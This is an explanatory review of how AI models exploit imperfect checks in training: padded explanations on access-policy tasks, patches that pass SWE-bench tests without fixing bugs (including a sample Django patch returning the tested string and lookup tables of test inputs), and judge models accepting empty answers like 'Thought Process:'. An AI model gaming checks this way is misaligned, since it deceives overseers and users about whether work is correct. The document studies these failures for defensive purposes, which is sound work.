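The model beat the sufficiency check by citing nearly everything. At the end of the first run, its explanations averaged 0.940 on that check, while their exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact check raised the exact score to an average of 0.871. Over both seeds, training with the sufficiency check left the exact score 0.218 lower than training with the exact check did. About 0.14 of that gap was improvement the model missed, and the other 0.08 was a decline from its starting score.

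By the end, the model cited an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in the other, compared with about 4 under the exact check. One late explanation of a blocked email cited eight features, including the user's role, missing login, earlier violations and the personal data in the message, but only three of the eight mattered. The explanation scored 1.00 on the sufficiency check and 0.55 on the exact check. It might well look thorough to a human reader. A limit on length would not have helped, because the padded explanations were about as long as the faithful ones.

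The recall-only check failed in the same way, ending at 0.974 while the exact score was 0.692. Neither check penalizes irrelevant features, so Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any such score.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) had already shown another easy way to inflate sufficiency. They studied explanations that highlight the words behind a text classifier's prediction. The sufficiency test runs the classifier on the highlighted words alone, and a companion test runs it on the remaining words alone. Hsia and colleagues added a program that recognised these cut-up texts and changed the classifier's confidence to suit the test, while leaving its normal predictions and explanations unchanged. On film reviews, randomly chosen highlights then scored 0.77 on the two tests combined, compared with 0.37 for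 the best real method without the added program.

The decision-word check failed because the model stopped learning from it. The model had been told the decision, so all eight explanations nearly always got full marks, and equal scores give training nothing to reinforce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that a model learns slowly from a score that varies little, however accurate the score is. The final exact score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score. A model that had to make the decision itself would presumably have learned something from this check, at least until its decisions were reliably right.

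Misreading did more damage than random errors did in the programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, where reversing 15% of verdicts did little harm. The percentages are not comparable, however, because a check with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features gets something wrong in about 80% of explanations. The result also depends on the training method. In an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the run with 15% misreading fell to 0.083, and even one run with the exact check fell to 0.401.

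### Why errors that preserve the ranking are tolerable

The outdated policy and the language model judge both gave wrong scores but did no measurable harm, because training uses only the advantage, which is an explanation's score relative to the mean and spread of its group. If a check scores all eight explanations 0.3 too low, the mean also falls by 0.3 and every advantage stays the same. If it halves every score, the spread also halves and the advantages are practically unchanged. The error can differ between requests, as long as it affects all explanations of the same request alike. Training goes wrong when the check ranks worse explanations above better ones, and selection error measures how often that happens.

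By the end of training, the outdated check scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the models trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact check. The judge's scores were too high at the start, so the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it. But in the audit the judge ranked explanations fairly well, and the run ended at 0.865. This was one run with one judge, which only had to list the features a text mentions, and judging the overall quality of an answer leaves far more room for error.

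This tolerance applies to training, not to approving individual explanations. If an explanation deserves 0.9 but the check gives it 0.6, it fails a pass mark of 0.7, however well the check ranks it against others. An outdated policy is also a poor guide to whether the decision itself was right.

Arunkumar and colleagues also conclude that optimistic errors are worse than pessimistic ones. They fit the damage, meaning the shortfall from the exact-check runs, with the formula

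damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal,

where β is 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. They fitted the formula after these runs had finished, however, and it predicts only about half the damage from the decision-word check.

The difference between the two kinds of check depends partly on the last factor. The sufficiency check and the 15% misreading check had similar selection errors and did similar total damage, averaging 0.218 and 0.208. The sufficiency check looks worse in the formula because it did this damage in fewer effective steps. In practice, it matters more to someone relying on the scores that the sufficiency check reported near-perfect quality, while the misreading check reported lower quality than the model had, which would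 at least prompt a second look.

### How well the result replicated

The researchers repeated the experiments with different training software, using the same Qwen model and a Phi model of similar size. In all ten new runs with the sufficiency check, the model ended below its exact-check counterpart, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. The direction of the effect therefore replicated, but the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers tested whether differences in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision or length of training explained the discrepancy, and none did.

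The optimistic checks stood out more clearly this time. In the runs most like the originals, the drops were 0.083 and 0.093 with sufficiency, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 with 15% misreading. One run with the decision-word check dropped by 0.094, about as much as with sufficiency, while its scores on the check stayed near perfect, so a model can evidently drift even when it gets almost no signal.

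More preparation before training made the Phi model more vulnerable, raising the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need a certain level of competence before it can exploit the check, although extra preparation had no clear effect on Qwen. The sufficiency check overstated quality in every setup, by 0.14 to 0.31. An audit can therefore indicate that a check is exploitable, but not how much quality will be lost.

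No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, and these results all come from one family of artificial policies. In the original experiments, the decision-word, recall-only and judge results each rest on a single run.

The researchers also tried 14 real public policies. A model that had learned to pad on the artificial policies kept padding on these, covering 96.5% of a minimal reason on average with a precision of 0.702. Its average exact score, 0.779, was the highest of any model tested, though the margins of error overlap. The exact score is only one possible measure, and it penalises padding lightly when many of a request's features are relevant. Training directly on the public policies caused no measurable damage, whichever check was used. Their minimal reasons are only one or two features long, and the untrained model already scored 0.759.

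### Checking outcomes and checking grounds

Checking outcomes is enough when people need only the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome checks where a reliable and complete measure of the answer exists, and feedback on the reasoning in most other cases. The decision-word check reliably measured the decision but gave no information about the grounds, so passing it gave no assurance about the part of the work that the model was doing.

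Rewarding outcomes can also make the stated reasoning less useful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answers. They cut its reasoning short at various points to see whether the answer changed, and had a second model infer the answer from the reasoning, with and without the original question. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and on 17 the answer became harder to infer from it. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

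Adding the two measures to the reward raised scores on both without reducing accuracy. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning than an independent test would provide, because the same measures were used for training and evaluation. Checks on reasoning can fail badly when a model is trained to pass them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a learned checker of mathematical steps. The checker came to give scores above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right.

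A reason can justify a decision under a policy even if it isn't why the decider made that decision. The exact check on access decisions tests only whether the reason justifies the decision, which can be computed from the policy without any information about the model. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied what led a model to its answers. They gave it algebra problems along with a worked solution that it was told not to use. A second model, given only the text, then picked the best of 16 responses. This selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

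The scoring model penalised the model for admitting that it had used the solution, and could not detect when it used the solution without saying so. Ferreira and colleagues therefore replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and gave the scoring model that result along with the text. Misleading explanations became less common.

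## Software patches graded by test suites

The access policies that Arunkumar and colleagues used were small enough for a computer to check every possible request. Most software accepts too many inputs for that, so programmers check a sample. A *test* runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a *test suite* is a collection of tests. Suites run quickly and automatically, so developers use them to train AI models to program and to compare the finished models.

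Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' programmers later fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. Each problem has two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second group checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else, so its tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The model gets the problem report and the code but not the tests, and its patch succeeds only if every test passes.

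In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, now called SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, described this smaller set's error rate as "relatively low".

### How a wrong patch passes

One of the problems concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django mishandled web pages whose content arrived as a *memoryview*, a Python object that gives access to a block of bytes. The project's own fix, called the *reference fix* here, converts the object to ordinary bytes. In simplified form:

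```python
# Reference fix
def make_bytes(value):
    if isinstance(value, memoryview):
        return bytes(value)

# Wrong patch
def make_bytes(value):
    if isinstance(value, memoryview):
        return b"memoryview"

# Test: both versions pass
assert make_bytes(memoryview(b"memoryview")) == b"memoryview"
```

A language model wrote the wrong patch when asked to beat the test. A website using it would send the word "memoryview" in place of any file that reached it in this form. The model also wrote a second wrong patch that looks more like an honest mistake. This second patch decodes the bytes as text and encodes them again, which works for the word in the test but fails on bytes that are not valid text, such as the database contents in the original report.

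No finite test suite can rule out patches that pass its tests without fixing the program if the program has to handle inputs that the suite leaves out. A programmer can always list the tested inputs with their expected results, however many there are, and leave the program unchanged for everything else.

Extra tests work much better against honest errors. Suppose a patch gives wrong results on 10% of inputs, and the tests are a random sample of inputs. The patch has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing three tests, but only about a 0.003% chance of passing a hundred. A patch that is wrong on 1% of inputs still has about a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests. Real tests are not random samples, since programmers choose the cases they think of, and honest mistakes often occur in the cases they missed.

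*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between tests and task with three nested sets. The behaviour that the tests check is part of the behaviour that the task requires, which is part of everything the reference fix does. A passing patch can be wrong in any required behaviour that the tests don't check. It may also differ from the reference fix in ways that the task leaves open, and those differences are not errors. Wrong passes are therefore hard to count, because a program can detect that two patches behave differently, but somebody has to decide whether the difference is an error.

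### Hackability depends on the attacker

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often an attacker can pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified without solving the problem. The audit covered 49 problems from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The first attacker, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, received the problem report, the tests from the first group and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which were labelled as the answer it must not give. It could then propose up to three patches.

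An attacker may pass the tests by producing the real fix, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix. Rajan first compared the text and discarded copies. Another model then wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked those that the problem report describes. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose result changed, and then ran the script on the patch. If the patch's result differed from the reference fix's on any remaining input, Rajan counted the problem as hackable.

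Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, on 14 problems. On three of these problems, every passing patch was the reference fix itself, which left 11 hackable problems out of 49, or 22.4%. The first version of the audit did not compare passing patches with the reference fix, so it counted all 14 problems and gave 28.6%, which other papers still quote as 28.5%. Rajan then ran a stronger attacker three times with the same instructions and three times without the excerpt from the reference fix. The table shows the share of the 49 problems in each category, averaged over the three runs for the stronger attacker.

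| Attacker | Some patch passes | A passing patch differs from the reference fix | It differs on an input from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. It also rises with the number of tries. The stronger attacker beat 28 or 29 of the 49 problems in each run with the excerpt, but it beat 35 at least once across those runs.

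The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference fix elsewhere may be a valid alternative. For example, one Django patch handles an empty list correctly, as the report asks, while the reference fix handles every kind of empty collection. The weaker attacker's rate is 16.3% when counting only the patches that a human reader labelled as hacks. Nobody read the stronger attacker's patches. The rates may also be too low for a given attacker, because a script that tries a dozen inputs can miss a difference.

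The row without the excerpt is probably closest to training, where a model does not normally see the reference fix, although this attacker could still read the tests. In this row, 28 of the 91 passing patches over the three runs were the reference fix. When a fix is short, solving the problem may be the easiest way to pass. The attacker may also have remembered the answer. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce reference fixes or wording from some SWE-bench problems, and GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix after seeing part of a sentence from that problem's report.

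Rajan also looked at 134 sets of published SWE-bench results. AI systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the problems that the stronger attacker had hacked than on other problems of similar difficulty. Most of this gap reflects which problems are possible to pass, so it is limited evidence that the systems were exploiting weak tests. The attacker had hacked 28 of the 32 problems on which it could pass at all, and the gap for all 32 was almost as large, at 27.1 points. Pooling the three attacker runs left a modest additional effect.

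### How many passing patches are wrong

Developers who train models on passing patches need to know what share of those patches are wrong. Rajan estimated this share for 5,016 agent runs from SWE-smith, a public project. The project's developers had kept these runs because their patches passed the tests, then used the runs to train a coding model.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, taking one per problem and leaving out exact copies. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the problem report describes. A Claude model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 to be harmless, for example because only the order or format of the output differed, and left 18 undecided. A second Claude model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. The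 share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person reviewed any of the cases, and models from the same family wrote the scripts and made the judgements, so they may miss the same errors.

The wrong fixes include a login service that no longer requires an encrypted connection, and a patch that recognises the random numbers the test uses and looks up the answers in a table.

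The 6.9% cannot be compared directly with the hackability rates, which are shares of problems that an attacker can beat at least once. The 6.9% is a share of passing patches, written by agents that had been asked to solve the problems, not to beat the tests. It therefore gives the risk that a passing patch is wrong. Calculating how often wrong patches pass would also require a count of the wrong patches that the tests rejected.

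Estimates of the same kind vary enormously between audits:

| Passing patches | Audit | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | Rajan | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | Rajan | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | Rajan | 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | Rajan | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Five coding benchmarks | Yao and colleagues | 4,487 | 34.4% |

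Yao and colleagues used two AI agents to check patches. The first divided the task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference fix passed and the patch failed. The second agent then decided whether the task description actually required what the test checked. The original tests for one data compression task checked only that the result was smaller than an earlier version. The patch met this check by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which left it unreadable. Rejecting all the patches the agents caught lowered the success rate across the five benchmarks from 50.6% to 33.2%.

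The two audits overlap on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose developers set out to avoid weak tests. Rajan reports that Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches there, while Rajan confirmed less than 1% as wrong. However, Rajan's scripts found that 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference fix on a stated requirement. Two models reviewed these cases and agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12. The audits covered different models and runs, but they may well have found similar numbers of differences and disagreed mainly about which ones counted as errors. Rajan's count is a lower bound, and the 34.4% depends on the second agent being right about what each task requires.

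### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what weak tests do to a model during training, which audits of finished patches do not show. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules in advance, then trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 short programming exercises. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, for 400 steps each.

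During training, the copy graded by the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other copy, but the two did not differ measurably in skill. On exercises that neither had trained on, graded with the larger kind of test suite, the second copy scored 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of Zhang's estimate was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as tolerable. Both copies improved over the untrained model.

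Zhang counted an attempt as a wrong pass if it passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. Wrong passes made up about 15% of rewarded attempts both early and late in training. An audit under human-approved rules found that 47.57% of them contained incorrect code. In most of the others, the generated tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs the exercise did not allow.

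Separate 800-step runs with two other small models also showed no growth in wrong passes. The results were precise enough to rule out a moderate increase for only one of these models. For the other, a rise of about four points would probably have gone unnoticed.

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from better tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming competition problems. On a separate benchmark, the model solved 38.5% of problems on the first try before this training, 37.0% after training with an existing set of tests called TACO, and 39.4% after training with the paper's stronger tests. The difference was larger with ten tries per problem, when the model solved 57.1% after training with TACO and 64.8% after training with the stronger tests.

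The two results may differ because the weak tests in the two experiments passed different shares of wrong programs. When He and colleagues checked programs written by another Qwen model, only 61% of those that passed the TACO tests were correct, and only 17.8% on the hardest problems. Zhang's exercises were much shorter, and most passing attempts were correct. The two sets of tests in the competition experiment may also have differed in how often they rejected correct programs, so accepting fewer wrong programs may not explain the whole benefit.

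The loopholes in Zhang's experiment were accidental, but EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, planted loopholes deliberately and still had trouble getting models to use them. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check for *Investigating reward hacking*. For example, one kind accepted any program with a certain comment, and another let the program change the inputs used to compute the expected answer. The problem descriptions contained hints that a model could use to work out the loophole.

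Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these checks very slowly, if at all, unless they were told to look for loopholes. In one training run, the gap between scores on the exploitable check and a secure one grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Part of this gap came from genuine attempts that were wrong but passed weak tests.

### Which loopholes training finds

A loophole affects training only if the model writes something that uses it. Egashira and colleagues found this with their trigger words, and EleutherAI's experiments suggest that a model may know how to exploit a check without doing so. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS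 still exploited the check in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A hackability rate measured with an attacker told to cheat would not show this difference.

The loophole also has to earn more reward than honest work, and training does not favour a wrong program over a right one when both pass in the same group of attempts. In Zhang's experiment, about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program had only wrong programs pass. Those were the only groups in which training reinforced wrong code alone.

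Even there, wrong passes did not become more common, probably because a mistake that passes on one exercise doesn't help on another, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum in the arithmetic experiments. Zhang examined the exercise with the most persistent wrong passes and found 55 wrong programs, all different. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit anything.

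That conclusion may not hold for a model that learns a general habit of writing code just to pass the test, because finding the output a test checks for and returning it works on many problems, even though each resulting patch works on only one. The GPT-OSS results show that such a habit can carry over to unfamiliar loopholes, at least after training on examples. Rajan also cites evidence that models have learned reward hacking in production coding environments. Zhang makes no claim about models larger than 1.5 billion parameters or about longer tasks, where a model has more to gain from a shortcut.

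Developers can estimate part of the risk in advance by sampling the model they are about to train. Zhang had the model, before training it, attempt each exercise 16 times and recorded how many of the attempts that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. These scores predicted where wrong passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were wrong passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. But such an audit finds only loopholes the model already uses by accident, so it could miss one that a more capable model discovers halfway through training.

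### Repairing the tests

Wrong passes tend to cluster in a few exercises, so repairing the tests takes less work. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the wrong passes. The obvious repair is to add tests, which language models can write in large numbers.

He and colleagues have a model write programs that generate test inputs, because models are poor at writing large, valid inputs directly. One kind of generator targets mistakes that programmers are likely to make. For example, a competition problem gives a row of squares with different heights and asks how far one can walk to the right without going uphill. A solution that recounts the walk from every starting square passes on small or random inputs but runs out of time on the generator's input of 100,000 squares in strictly descending order. To find the expected outputs, they run existing human-written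 solutions and keep an output only if at least 90% of them agree.

Model-written tests are unreliable without a trusted solution to check them against. Rajan asked a model for tests that would block known exploits and ran each one on the reference fix, which should pass any valid test. The fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some of those 65 contained programming errors, and another required a Django function that encodes special characters to decode them. Adding such tests to a training set would penalise correct patches.

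A useful test must also fail on the wrong patch, and a language model's judgment of whether it does is unreliable. In one run, the judge model reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable problems, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Rajan later required every new test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch when run, and the method then produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

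Each of these tests blocks a known wrong patch but may let others through. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then beat the tests on 23 of 100 problems that Rajan sampled from the new version. One of its patches, which was supposed to rewrite database queries, was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 problems in DeepSWE, so more careful test writing may well help. Repeated rounds of attack and repair are a general way to strengthen checks.

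Reviewers who read the tests seem to find fewer loopholes than attackers who try to exploit them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the earlier version of SWE-bench Pro, in which an automatic filter selected suspicious problems for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found tests that covered too little of the task on 4.1% of all problems, while human engineers named this as the main fault on 9.4%. Rajan's 23% is higher partly because an attacker needs only one gap that lets a wrong patch through.

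The audit found that about 30% of the problems were broken in some way, including some with tests that were too strict. Overly strict tests are a particular risk when maintainers add tests, because a suite written for one solution may reject other correct ones. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. One suite required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentioned. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro were unsolvable because of ambiguous reports or overly narrow tests.

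Tests that are too strict can also reward a model for remembering a project's later code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. One required an option called "edit_only" that the problem description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later Django release. Its patch was correct, but the pass was poor evidence of how well the model would do on an unfamiliar project.

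### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

A maintainer usually decides whether to accept, or *merge*, a patch into a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these decisions with test results. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches written by AI models released between 2024 and 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

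The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

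Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected many others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and those were not wrong passes in the sense used so far, because a test suite does not measure style. Much of the newer Claude models' progress in the study was in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker.

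The study probably understates what the models could achieve with help, since they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The maintainers had no automatic checks, although they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

Records of actual merges are harder to interpret. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) finds that projects merged 57% of AI agents' proposals to make programs faster and 65% of people's. These figures may include proposals that failed their tests. Half of the merged AI proposals were accepted within about two minutes, which leaves little time for careful review.

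*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), another study of performance fixes written by agents, found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged. For most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the fix had made anything faster.

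## Answers graded by language models

Much of what people ask of language models, such as summaries or medical advice, has no single expected result that an answer key or test suite could check for. Even a short science answer can be correctly worded in more ways than a fixed rule covers. Developers therefore often use another language model to grade the answers.

A *reward model* gives each answer a numerical score. Developers build one by repeatedly asking people which of two answers they prefer, then training the model to predict those choices. A *judge* reads an answer and gives a verdict, often just yes or no. It may also see the question, a reference answer or a list of criteria. The judge that caused no harm in the access-decision experiments had a much narrower task.

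### True scores that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized answers against one reward model and treated the scores of a second as the true scores, because human ratings would have cost too much. The second model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

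They then optimized against the smaller models in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the language model itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, it does change. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the answers had drifted with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

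where the sum runs over all possible answers x, P(x) is the probability of an answer after optimization, and Q(x) is its probability before. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as optimization favours answers that used to be rare. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of KL, these curves fit the true score R:

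- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is 0 for the average answer before optimization. The constant α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further drift reduces it. Both constants depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. The second curve is probably inaccurate very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

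The following example uses the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are invented values.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL, in nats | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true score peaks at about 43 sampled answers, and by 60,000 most of the gain is gone. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, because the highest score in a larger sample is higher on average, so someone who saw only that score would keep sampling.

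For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it rises to about 1.36 at d = 2.7 and falls back to zero by d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models gave better true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one hardly changed where the true score peaked.

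The reinforcement learning curve also suggests a remedy, since it predicts that the final true score will be βd log k higher if developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model for each. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. Their experiment also cannot detect errors in the 6-billion-parameter model, such as high scores for answers that only appear to be what people want.

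### When a limit on drift is not enough

Developers commonly penalize KL divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward, to keep the language model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at any given amount of drift, though they caution that this result may depend on training settings.

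*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on drift can fail completely. The reward is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t, so enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², a heavy tail, then errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a million. Raising their share to 1% of answers adds at least 10 points to the average reward and requires about 0.08 nats of drift. Raising the share of errors above a million to one answer in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but requires only about 0.00015 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), either change would require about 10 nats.

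The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high under any limit on KL. Nearly all the answers stay the same, so their average true value barely changes if true value is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises its average without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

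The theorem shows that such a failure is possible, but it might never occur in training. The scores from the two reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. A targeted search found some texts with unusually high scores, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

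Capping the reward rules out this failure, because no answer can then score high enough to make up for being rare. A judge that outputs only yes or no caps the reward automatically, but it can still fail if a wrong answer that passes is easy to produce every time.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated how language-model judges can be fooled in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, after one of their training runs collapsed. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge comparing each answer with a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to a few words. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the outputs as correct. A small KL penalty during training did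 not prevent the collapse.

The researchers then submitted ten empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The ten were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the two openings above, and the word "solution" in four languages. The judges could see the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the submission did not contain it.

| Judge | Version | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate |
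|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 2024 | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | September 2024 | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | September 2024 | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | January 2025 interface | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | January 2025 interface | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |

The accuracy figures come from VerifyBench, a set of answers with verdicts checked by people. The last column gives the highest rate at which the judge accepted any one empty answer on any one set of questions. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time but a comma only 0.3% of the time. Newer judges may well reject these particular phrases, but in this table ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how often a judge accepted empty answers. The larger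 Qwen judge was five points more accurate than the smaller one but accepted five times as many empty answers.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. In support of this, removing the question from the larger Qwen judge's instructions cut its acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Removing the question is also risky on general reasoning questions, because a judge may need it to tell whether two wordings mean the same thing.

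Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five verdicts was less reliable, lowering the larger judge's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raising the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Blocking a list of known phrases would not be enough either. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for similar phrases, and one they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic questions.

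Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on mathematics problems against a yes-or-no judge ten times, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on a fixed set of mathematics answers and then used them to train a model. A rule-based grader checked every answer first. The judge then checked only the answers the grader had rejected, so that correct answers in unusual notation could still be accepted.

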